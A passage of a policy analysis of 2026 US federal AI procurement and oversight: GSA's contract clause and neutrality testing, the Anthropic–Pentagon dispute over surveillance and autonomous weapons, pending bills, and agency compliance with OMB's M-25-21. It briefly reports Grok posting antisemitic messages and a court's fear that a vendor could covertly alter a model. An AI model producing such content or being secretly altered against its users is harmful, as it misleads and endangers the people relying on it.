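The clause is in force, but it is not yet a formal regulation. GSA issued it at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing rules that applies to a whole category of contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the deviation remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes formal rulemaking, which will include another round of comments but has not been scheduled. Officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. Wiley, a law firm, reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts on 6 November.

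GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the official notice of the June draft, had left both routes open. The deviation was quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval, just as it could withdraw OMB's memoranda.

The neutrality duty is now much narrower. A contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when it answers factual questions. The ban on embedding partisan judgments is gone. The government can still ask how a vendor tests for breaches of the unbiased AI principles, although the clause no longer lists those principles. It can also still run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.

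GSA also dropped the four roles. Duties now pass to a subcontractor only if it handles government data, and the main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. A contractor does not have to pass the limits on foreign control down to the makers of fully open models, meaning models whose code, training data and weights are all published. This exemption does not cover models for which only the weights are published.

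If GSA ends an order for cause, the contractor now pays at most 25% of that order's value towards removing the system. On a $2 million order where removal costs $3 million, the limit is $500,000. Under the March draft, the contractor could have owed all $3 million if the cause was a breach of the neutrality principles. But the government may now suspend an LLM "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor resolved the performance problem.

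The clause's performance terms mostly help an agency check how well the model works. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that makes the model markedly more biased, less truthful or less safe. The office can run its own test claims on the live system, as the reliability tests described earlier require. The March draft would also have given it 30 days' access to a major new version before the vendor withdrew the old one, if the vendor could reasonably arrange it, which is enough time to run the full set of test claims on both. An office that wants at most 1 wrongful refusal in 1,000 must still write that limit into its own order, because a vendor could make "reasonable efforts" and still supply a model that errs far more often.

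### Can anyone measure neutrality?

Suppose an official asks a model whether a $15 federal minimum wage would reduce employment. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would eliminate about 1.4 million jobs and lift about 900,000 people out of poverty. Economists have disagreed for decades about the size of such job losses. One model's answer might include only the job losses, and another's only the poverty figure. Neither answer would misstate the estimate, so an accuracy test that checked each statement against an answer key would pass both.

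A neutrality test would have to examine what each answer leaves out and how answers change with the wording of the question. Testers could collect several hundred contested questions that officials actually ask and write two versions of each, leaning in opposite directions, such as "Why does a higher minimum wage destroy jobs?" and "Why is it a myth that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs?" They would run each version several times, then compare how often the model refuses, challenges the premise or gives evidence for the other side. Testers could make most of these counts with little political judgment.

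Whoever chooses the questions for a neutrality test can influence which vendor fails, because a list about immigration and gender may reveal different slants from a list about policing and taxes. Reaching an overall verdict is even harder, because it depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 60% of conservative readers and 10% of liberal readers think an answer leans left. On a panel split evenly between the two groups, 35% will say it leans left. If four fifths of the panel are conservative, 50% will. A second language model could judge the answers cheaply, but it would bring whatever slant it had learned.

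Treating both sides alike can also make a model less accurate. The scientific evidence is overwhelming that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, though politicians disagree about it. A model that gave each view equal space would look politically neutral but mislead the reader. Here the order's two principles conflict, and its text does not specify which comes first. They are easier to reconcile on the minimum wage, where the evidence is mixed and a good answer gives the range of estimates and explains why they differ.

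The word "intentionally" creates a separate difficulty, because a model may lean one way as a result of the text it learned from, without anyone at the vendor intending it. Tests of the model's answers can detect the lean, but an agency could establish intent only from the vendor's instructions to its staff and records of the model's training. GSA's final wording avoids this problem because it bases compliance on the vendor's efforts.

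A benefits office could use paired files, as in the test for concealed loyalty, to check whether a former trade union employee and a former church employee with otherwise identical claims get the same result. This is a narrower measure that matters more to claimants, and the right answer does not depend on who is judging. The office would learn very little from the minimum wage question about how the model handles medical files.

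### Contractors' objections

The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association, made the fullest case against the drafts. In *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, it argued that many historical and scientific questions have no single true answer, and that the March text might require vendors to stop their AI systems from refusing to explain how to build weapons. It also warned that the burdens would drive companies away, reducing competition and raising prices.

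This argument is stronger for small firms because some of the costs are fixed. As an illustration, paperwork and monitoring that cost $200,000 a year would add 1% to a $20 million contract and 40% to a $500,000 one. However, a large part of the cost would come from protecting data, and few people think the government should give up that protection.

The more persuasive complaint was that contractors cannot control their suppliers. Most contractors use another company's model, and they told GSA that the big developers offer standard terms, do not negotiate them with each customer, and do not sign separate statements of compliance for each contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a firm could configure its product perfectly and still be liable for a slant in the underlying model. According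 to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026), the software company Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The chip maker Nvidia objected that a company that publishes an open model may never see any government data or know that an agency is using the model, so it could not comply and its model would be shut out.

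GSA addressed much of this by tying duties to the handling of data, as Nvidia had asked. The remaining problem is that small contractors cannot change frontier developers' standard terms. The coalition suggested that GSA negotiate with those developers itself and publish a list of accepted models. That seems better than asking hundreds of resellers to seek the same promises from the same few companies, since GSA has far more bargaining power than any reseller.

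Contractors also disliked the government's secret tests. GSA treats its benchmarks as government data, and the June draft required it to reveal them only if it acted against a vendor for bias. Secrecy keeps vendors from training on an accuracy test, but it is harder to defend for a neutrality test, because the vendor may not know what the tester means by "neutrality." The trade group ACT (2026) proposed a sensible compromise. The government would describe its benchmarks in general terms when it signs the contract, keep that description fixed, and give the vendor time to correct a failure, but it could keep the exact questions secret.

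### A political test, unevenly applied?

Civil-society groups objected more to letting politicians define bias than to testing for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other groups made the unbiased AI principles one of their main complaints about the June draft. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) records their reactions to the final clause. Corynne McSherry of EFF supports evaluating models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears that officials could label content ideological to reject a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks an administration could still use the clause to press vendors towards its agenda, though with much less room than before. GSA's spokesperson replied that the agency had worked closely with commenters and clarified contractors' obligations.

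The worry is reasonable because the government can influence a vendor without making a formal finding. If a vendor knows the government may test for undefined content and suspend its product at any time, it has a reason to avoid answers that might annoy officials. A vendor that sells the same model to everyone may also change the answers the public gets.

The dispute over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is about whether the government applies its principles to vendors it favours. In July 2025, the month of the order, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In August, the advocacy group Public Citizen and its allies asked OMB to keep Grok out of federal agencies because, they said, the model failed the administration's own test. In September, GSA announced an agreement to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents each. The coalition wrote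 to OMB again in October. OMB's December memorandum applied the same documentation requirements to every LLM and did not single out Grok. The coalition wrote a third time in February 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women without their consent.

The coalition's case is strong on truthfulness but weaker on neutrality than it first appears, because there is an exception for judgments that users can readily see. Shortly before the July posts, xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It published those instructions, so it could argue that the exception applies. On that reading, a vendor may deliberately slant its model if it discloses the slant, but a vendor whose model is slanted by accident has to explain why.

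A few bad answers would not prove that a model breaks the principles in ordinary use, and other companies' models have given embarrassing answers too. Putting the same questions to every model that agencies can buy, and publishing each model's scores, would answer the charge of favouritism. GSA has reserved the right to run such tests but has no duty to publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it holds Grok to the same standard as competing models.

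## Limits on weapons and domestic surveillance

GSA withdrew its any-lawful-use term in June 2026. By then the Department of Defense had begun removing Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, for refusing a similar term. Anthropic would not let the department use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

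In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the department was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to block some uses.

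Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals court opinion, gives many of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
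| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic goes to court in California and Washington |
| August | The California judge rules for Anthropic |
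| 25 September | The Washington appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

A supply-chain designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems. This one also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that there were two cases because the department had relied on two separate legal designations.

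The rulings went opposite ways but do not formally contradict each other. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. The appeals court considered a 2018 law on government supply chain security. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work. The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude under the 2018 law, despite losing in California.

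Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the petition and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

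The petition was still pending on 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Even if Anthropic wins, the ruling might come too late to restore its position. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), and no court has ordered it to buy Claude again.

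### Reliability and authority

Anthropic's reason for the weapons limit was technical. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Tests of error rates could refute this claim, and it may stop being true as models improve.

The answer also depends on where the weapon operates. Suppose a drone searches a city with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 belong to the enemy. It recognises 95% of the enemy vehicles and mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for enemy vehicles, so it would attack 95 enemy vehicles and 99 civilian ones. In a desert with 100 enemy vehicles and 100 civilian ones, the same drone would attack 95 enemy vehicles and one civilian one. A commander might reasonably use it in the desert but not in the city.

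Unreliability is a weaker reason to limit AI surveillance than to limit AI weapons. The main objection to mass surveillance is about civil liberties, and a model that never made a mistake would make such surveillance more effective.

The Pentagon argues that a vendor has no authority to limit lawful military use, however good or bad its model is. In January Hegseth said the department would judge models on accuracy and relevance, "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", as quoted in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. There is a good case for this. Elected leaders, not companies, answer for military decisions, and a commander cannot stop mid-operation to negotiate with a supplier.

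The government was free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from its competitors, but the designation went further by restricting what other contractors could use. The appeals court majority justified the designation partly by the risk that Anthropic would secretly or unilaterally alter the model. That risk differs from a contract term, which both sides can read before signing.

Anthropic may be right that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon may also be right that a company is the wrong body to forbid that use. A contract term that allows any lawful use protects people only as far as existing law does. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive.

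### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers how the department approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. The January 2023 version distinguishes three degrees of autonomy by what people do after they activate the weapon.

| Degree of autonomy | What the operator does | Example: drones sent against tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous ("human in the loop") | Selects individual targets or a specific group | The operator picks one column of tanks, and the drones attack only that column |
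| Human-supervised ("human on the loop") | Watches the weapon and can stop it | The drones find and attack tanks themselves while the operator monitors them |
| Fully autonomous ("human out of the loop") | Nothing further | The drones find and attack tanks with nobody watching |

Even in a semi-autonomous system, a person does not necessarily approve each shot, since one selection can cover a whole column.

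The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and determine that the use complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They do not have to control the weapon manually. For example, a commander might spend an hour studying an area, then send 40 drones to attack any air-defence radar they find there during the next six hours. The commander may well have met the standard, although nobody will see a target before a drone hits it.

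The practical argument for a flexible standard is that a ship's crew may have only seconds to intercept a missile, while an officer planning an attack on a building may have days. But the directive does not define "appropriate", so a court or an inspector has little to measure a decision against. Even the basic terms are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions need an update.

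The directive also normally requires three senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military uses the weapon, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need".

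Congress has so far mostly asked for information about this process. Under three successive defence acts, the department must report changes to the directive within 30 days, submit a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and report each waiver within 30 days. A waiver notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department need not send an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected, so a temporary exception could continue for years without Congress noticing. They suggest requiring regular updates.

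The Pentagon can still change the directive. President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days and review it every year. A contract signed in May that allows any lawful use could therefore permit more in October, even if its text stays the same.

### What existing law allows in surveillance

Domestic surveillance has a similar gap. The government normally needs a warrant to read someone's email or tap a phone, but it can buy large amounts of personal data from commercial brokers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this the data broker loophole and notes that it exposes people unconnected to any investigation.

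AI makes the gap more important because it reduces the labour needed to analyse bulk data. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to reconstruct one person's movements from purchased phone records. Doing this for a million people would take two million hours, or about 1,100 analysts working for a year. If a model could do it for ten cents a person, the job would cost $100,000. Agencies could have bought the same records before, but few could have afforded to examine them all.

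The Cato Institute recommends closing the loophole, requiring warrants where the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches would suggest them, and preventing agencies from reusing data for unrelated purposes. It wants these rules to apply whatever technology an agency uses. An agency could escape rules limited to AI by running a simple database search.

### Four proposals in Congress

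Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) in March 2026, soon after Anthropic's refusal. The bill would bar the department from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. NOTUS reports that Slotkin expected the Senate Armed Services Committee to include the bill in its draft of the annual defence act, and that the draft might also ban autonomous killing without human authorisation. The NOTUS account doesn't mention a waiver or an official who would certify compliance.

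Three later proposals differ most over whether fully autonomous weapons should be legal. The table draws on the text of the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act, 2026), NOTUS's account of the Gillibrand bill, and Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

| | Schiff's HALO Act (S. 4697) | Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Senate committee's defence bill |
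|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Legal within set limits, with an accountable commander | Mostly banned | Legal and encouraged, with human supervision and a way to stop them |
| Nuclear weapons | Bans removing people from decisions to start or end their use | Bans AI in launching or targeting them | Bans AI in decisions to launch or detonate them |
| Domestic surveillance | Detailed bans, including on tracking people's location without legal authority | Banned | Less specific protection than the other senators proposed |
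| Exceptions | A fixed list of exempt systems; no general waiver | Semi-autonomous missile defence and target tracking stay legal | Leaves unclear whether the directive's waiver survives |
| Who approves or certifies | The directive's senior officials; the secretary attests to Congress | Senior defence leaders, with notice to Congress | The directive's reviewers; the Pentagon's testing office checks performance |
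| Latest step | Referred to committee on 8 June | Introduced on 2 June | Negotiators released a final text on 8 December |

The HALO Act has the strictest controls on how weapons work. Designers would have to limit each system to a set time, area and group of targets, and the system would have to stop if it could not stay within those limits. If an unmanned weapon lost its communications link, it could not choose any target that a person had not already selected. This rule would limit a major military advantage of autonomy, which is that a drone can keep fighting when the enemy jams its signal. It would also prevent the drone from choosing new targets when nobody could call it back.

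Schiff's bill does not require a person to approve each strike either. It makes a "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, accountable for every engagement "or class of engagements". A general could be accountable for thousands of attacks without reviewing any of them. This accountability may make the general more careful about which systems to use, but it does not add a check on individual targets.

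The surveillance bans have a more serious flaw. They prohibit buying Americans' data from brokers, profiling people solely for exercising their rights, and using AI to infer someone's religion, immigration status or politics. But a later section exempts unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon. Read literally, these exemptions would let the Pentagon use an unarmed drone to follow protesters, or an AI agent to search purchased phone records. The bill's drafters probably did not intend this, since it applies the bans to "all activities of the Department", including intelligence analysis. They could fix the flaw by applying the exemptions only to the weapons rules.

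The certification has a similar inconsistency. About a year after enactment, the defence secretary would have to tell Congress whether each weapon in use complied and "immediately cease all use" of any that did not. Yet the secretary's plan to fix such a weapon could include a reason to keep using it in the meantime. Congress would need to say which rule prevails, because otherwise the department could keep using a non-compliant weapon as long as it gave a reason.

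Gillibrand's bill would ban most fully autonomous weapons, a simpler rule that is easier to check than a requirement of good judgment, and would require senior leaders to approve other high-consequence uses in advance. The ban could leave American forces at a disadvantage if an enemy used weapons that could act faster than a human operator. The exemption for missile defence covers the most obvious emergency, but perhaps not a large attack by drones that choose their own targets.

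The Senate committee took a milder approach. Its text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly. It would write the directive's review into law and require supervision, a manual fail-safe, records of how each weapon selected its targets, and a central list of failures and near misses. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang reports that the testing office that would check the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds, and it could do little checking without staff.

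The committee voted 18–9 to send the bill to the full Senate, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The House passed a less specific version on 22 July. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and its announcement does not mention autonomous weapons. The June provisions will be binding only if they survived the negotiations and become law.

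Members of Congress also cannot vote on these limits separately from other matters. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also covers warships, diplomacy, water projects and forests. Kelly voted against the committee's version in June, even though it contained his amendment, because he objected to its $1.15 trillion cost and to the war with Iran. Representative Foushee's amendments on human control and surveillance, described earlier, also sought to set limits through this bill.

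### Should the limits be in a statute?

Three advocacy groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the armed services committees in June that, without a statute, contractors and officials would write the rules. They argued that federal law does not clearly stop an AI weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control, and that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time. The groups want a human operator to approve each target, with enough time and information to judge it. This requirement would be far stricter than the directive or the Senate text.

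This position has some support in both parties. The letter quotes Vice President J.D. Vance, who told Air Force cadets in May that humans must make life-and-death decisions. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the defence bill.

The Pentagon can reply that it already complies. Its proposed contract term allowed only lawful uses, its directive already requires human judgment and a legal review, and there was no public evidence in April that it had put a frontier model in an autonomous weapon. If so, a statute that repeated the directive would burden the department little. Its main benefit would be to stop officials from changing the standard by themselves. The order to rewrite the directive makes the department's present compliance less reassuring, because the new version may require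 less.

A statute could become outdated, and updating it would take a vote in Congress. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could allow some waivers and have the rules expire after one or two years. The expiration date would force lawmakers to consider how the weapons had performed, but it would also let the limits lapse if Congress were deadlocked. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping the old rules in force until it passed new ones.

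### When human control becomes ceremonial

A law that requires human control may secure only the appearance of it. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that codifying the directive is necessary but not sufficient, because oversight must be "meaningful rather than ceremonial". Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, says that developers' decisions influence the outcome more as a system becomes more autonomous. A rule that applies only to the operator would not cover those decisions.

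Human involvement does not always prevent mistakes. In 2026, a missile attack on a school in Iran killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to identify targets, had relied on old information. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. The New Yorker reported that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. Some people speculated that Claude was involved, but Baker placed much more of the responsibility on Maven and the officials behind it. If Baker is right, requiring human approval would not have been enough to save the school, because the person approving the strike could have been looking at the same outdated record.

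Operators need time as well as information to review a target. If software proposes 200 targets an hour to one operator, the operator has 18 seconds for each. The operator could still satisfy a rule that requires only individual approval of each target. Giving each target a five-minute review would take 17 operators. The HALO Act permits, but does not require, tests of whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation.

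The Pentagon could measure operators' judgment in exercises. Testers could mix 50 schools and hospitals into 1,000 proposed targets, attach outdated military records to some of the 50, and count how many of the 50 the operators approve. They should run the exercise at the speed of a real campaign and, in some trials, give operators a second source, such as recent satellite pictures. If operators make far fewer mistakes with the second source, the law should require it. A statute could set a maximum approval rate for protected sites without disclosing the test images to an enemy.

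### Congress, courts or companies

The Cato Institute argues that Congress, not the courts or the bureaucracy, should decide these questions. Judge Lin took a similar view of the court's role, writing in the preliminary ruling for Anthropic that disputes over surveillance, lethal weapons and the extent of lawful use were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". A court can decide whether the Pentagon punished a company unlawfully, but that ruling would not settle which weapons a commander should use.

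Companies are poorly placed to set the limit for a different reason. Anthropic's terms covered only its own products, and the Pentagon had contracts with three of its competitors. A vendor's limit can delay a use or make it more expensive, but the Pentagon can usually switch to a company with fewer restrictions. Refusals built into a model have the same weakness, in addition to the problems discussed earlier. A statute would apply to every supplier and to systems the military builds itself.

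Congress had not legislated on the reliability of the Pentagon's AI models by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until it does, the decision stays with the department. A vendor's refusal can still be useful in the meantime, since Anthropic's drew public attention to the missing rules and several bills followed within months. The Cato Institute wants any weapons law to focus on the decision to use lethal force, because a broad ban could also stop the military from using AI for maintenance or security alerts. Such a narrow law would be easier to pass, but Congress would have to address the purchase and analysis of Americans' data separately.

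## Statutes, compliance and enforcement

No statute contains the seven minimum practices in M-25-21, and OMB left each agency to enforce them on itself. The first real test of this arrangement was the 3 April 2026 deadline for agencies to document the practices or stop using the AI systems.

### How agencies enforce M-25-21 against themselves

OMB gave agencies 365 days to prepare. After that, each agency had to be ready to show OMB its documents in a periodic review, in the annual inventory or on request, and to "safely discontinue" any high-impact system that did not comply. The shutdown has to be safe because stopping a system abruptly can also do harm, for example by ending REACH VET's alerts overnight.

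M-25-21 has no procedure for extending the deadline, unlike the 2024 memorandum, under which Veterans Affairs got extra time. But an agency has other ways to keep using a system that has not met every practice. Suppose the benefits office reaches April 2026 with Model B in use and no independent review of it. The office could finish the review or switch the model off. It could also try one of these:

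| Option | Who decides | What the office must show | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A written risk assessment finding that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | OMB within 30 days; the public, through a summary |
| Pilot exemption | The chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration; the practices where practicable; a chance to opt in or out where possible | Whoever keeps the agency's central record |
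| Decision that the use is not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official" | Written documentation that the use does not meet the definition | The chief AI officer; OMB on request; the public, through a summary |

A waiver is the hardest of these to get and keep. It excuses only the practices it names, and the chief AI officer must certify every year that it is still valid. The officer would also struggle to explain how letting a colleague read Model B's file increases anyone's risk. An office that wants to do as little work as possible will prefer to relabel the use as not high-impact, because that decision excuses all seven practices, needs no yearly renewal, and can come from a more junior official.

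The pilot exemption is also loose, because OMB does not define "limited". An agency that decides ten million claims a year could describe a two-year trial on 50,000 of them as limited, even though 50,000 is a large number of people to expose to an untested model.

M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline, assigns no outside inspector to check the documents, and gives claimants no right to sue. The chief AI officer has conflicting duties, having to promote AI within the agency as well as oversee compliance and decide on waivers. OMB has a similar conflict, since it also uses the memorandum to direct agencies to adopt AI faster. OMB does have informal power over agencies because it prepares the president's budget, and GAO and the agencies' inspectors general can investigate if they choose.

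The only formal sanction is to stop using the system. This threat is least believable when the system is useful, because stopping it would hurt the people it serves. OMB could more easily carry out a smaller threat, such as barring an agency from extending a system to new offices until the documents are complete.

### What happened on 3 April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the AI risk management deadline and compared their answers with their public inventories. The results, published in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, were mixed.

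| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Entries in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four other uses retired or returned to pre-deployment |
| Labor | It had paused or ended any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | It had removed uses that fell short, and its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Monitoring still in development and no completed independent review |
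| State | It had not decommissioned any use | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | It was still confirming the status of its uses | A records system no longer labelled high-impact; unmet requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | No reply | Two deployed systems no longer labelled high-impact |
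| General Services Administration | It had not had to end any use | No risk levels for any use |

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security's failure to do either is the most worrying because its systems include Mobile Fortify, an app its officers use to photograph people and confirm their identity by searching a biometric database. OMB presumes that face matching is a high-impact use.

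By then, Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days in a budget dispute. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse, because people had known the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology added that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

A missing update does not prove that a department did nothing, because M-25-21 required agencies to have their documents ready for OMB, which a department could have done without revising its public inventory. A completed inventory is not conclusive either, because agencies write the entries themselves. Veterans Affairs completed the fields for tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, but the entries do not show whether the tools were tested well.

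The EPA's failure is the clearest, because its own inventory shows a deployed high-impact system that had not met all the requirements. Unless the agency had a waiver, M-25-21 required it to stop using the system. FedScoop reports no OMB action against the EPA or any other agency.

There is also some evidence that the rule worked. Veterans Affairs took four high-impact systems out of use, and Labor and NASA say they stopped or removed others. If staff stopped using these systems, the deadline changed what agencies did as well as what they wrote. Outsiders cannot check this because agencies do not publish usage logs.

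FedScoop found hardly any waivers. It describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department's chief AI officer excused the tool from independent review, although it needed no waiver because the department did not class it as high-impact. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach. That would not necessarily be a problem, because outsiders can examine the reason given in a published waiver but may not notice when an agency changes a tool's classification.

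### Evasion or correction?

The Department of Energy's two relabelled systems were Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An assistant that summarises meetings is not a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, so its original label was probably a mistake. Copilot Studio is less clear, because its risk depends on what staff build with it. An agent that ranks job applicants can do harm that one answering questions about the canteen cannot.

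The EPA's records system could also be classified either way, depending on what it does. Software that files emails by subject has little effect on the public. If it also recommends which records to destroy, it could determine what a citizen or a court can later find out.

The timing of these changes looks suspicious but is weak evidence. An agency trying to avoid the practices would change labels just before the deadline, and so would an honest one that had put off a careful review. Better evidence would come from these checks:

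- Whether the use changed. If staff do exactly what they did before with the same output, the agency should be able to say what the first official got wrong.
- Whether labels moved in both directions. A careful review should find some systems that the agency had rated too low as well as too high.
- Whether the relabelled systems were the unprepared ones. If an agency relabelled mainly systems that lacked tests or reviews, it was probably avoiding the work.
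- Whether outsiders agree. Officials from another agency could classify the relabelled systems without seeing either label, mixed with other systems whose labels had stayed the same.

The second check could mislead, because agencies may have started by labelling too many systems high-impact, in which case honest corrections would mostly remove that label. The blind classification avoids this problem and would take little work, since FedScoop reported only three relabelled systems at Energy and the EPA.

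Auditors would also need to examine systems without the high-impact label, because an agency that has left the label off its riskiest systems can otherwise look fully compliant. Suppose auditors drew a random sample of 300 from the 3,166 unlabeled entries in the 2025 inventory and found that 15 should have had the label. That 5% error rate would imply about 158 mislabeled systems across the government, more than a third as many as the 445 that agencies reported as high-impact.

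### The earlier record

Agencies also had trouble with the previous rules, set out in the 2024 memorandum M-24-10, which required them to publish compliance plans by 23 September 2024. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, a review for the privacy group EPIC, found plans from 31 of 50 agencies. Many of the plans mostly repeated the memorandum. The Securities and Exchange Commission, asked about barriers to responsible AI use, said it planned to set up a working group to identify them.

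The Social Security Administration's compliance plan did not mention Insight, a tool that analyses disability decisions and alerts staff to possible problems. An inspector general's report had already described how analysts used Insight when recommending whether to uphold or reverse a decision. A fifth of the staff users who answered a survey reported problems with the accuracy of its flags. The plans described general procedures, and agencies had until December to list individual uses, so Tobin-Miyaji goes too far in concluding that the agency either did not consider the tool rights-impacting or was obscuring it. The example still shows the value of an outside inspector, because the public learned much more about Insight from the inspector general's report than from the compliance plan.

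The inventories were often no more helpful. The Treasury's entry for an "Account Management Chatbot" described its language software but not who would use it or who oversaw it. An auditor could not classify the chatbot from that description, let alone judge its safeguards.

Langevin cites a broader 2023 study, which found that fewer than 40% of the actions required by key federal AI laws and orders had verifiably happened. Nearly half of agencies had not published an inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning. Agencies may have done some of the required work without leaving public evidence. The study predates both OMB memoranda, so it does not measure compliance with M-25-21, but it suggests that agencies' difficulties in April 2026 were not peculiar to one administration or one set of rules.

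### Do agencies have enough staff?

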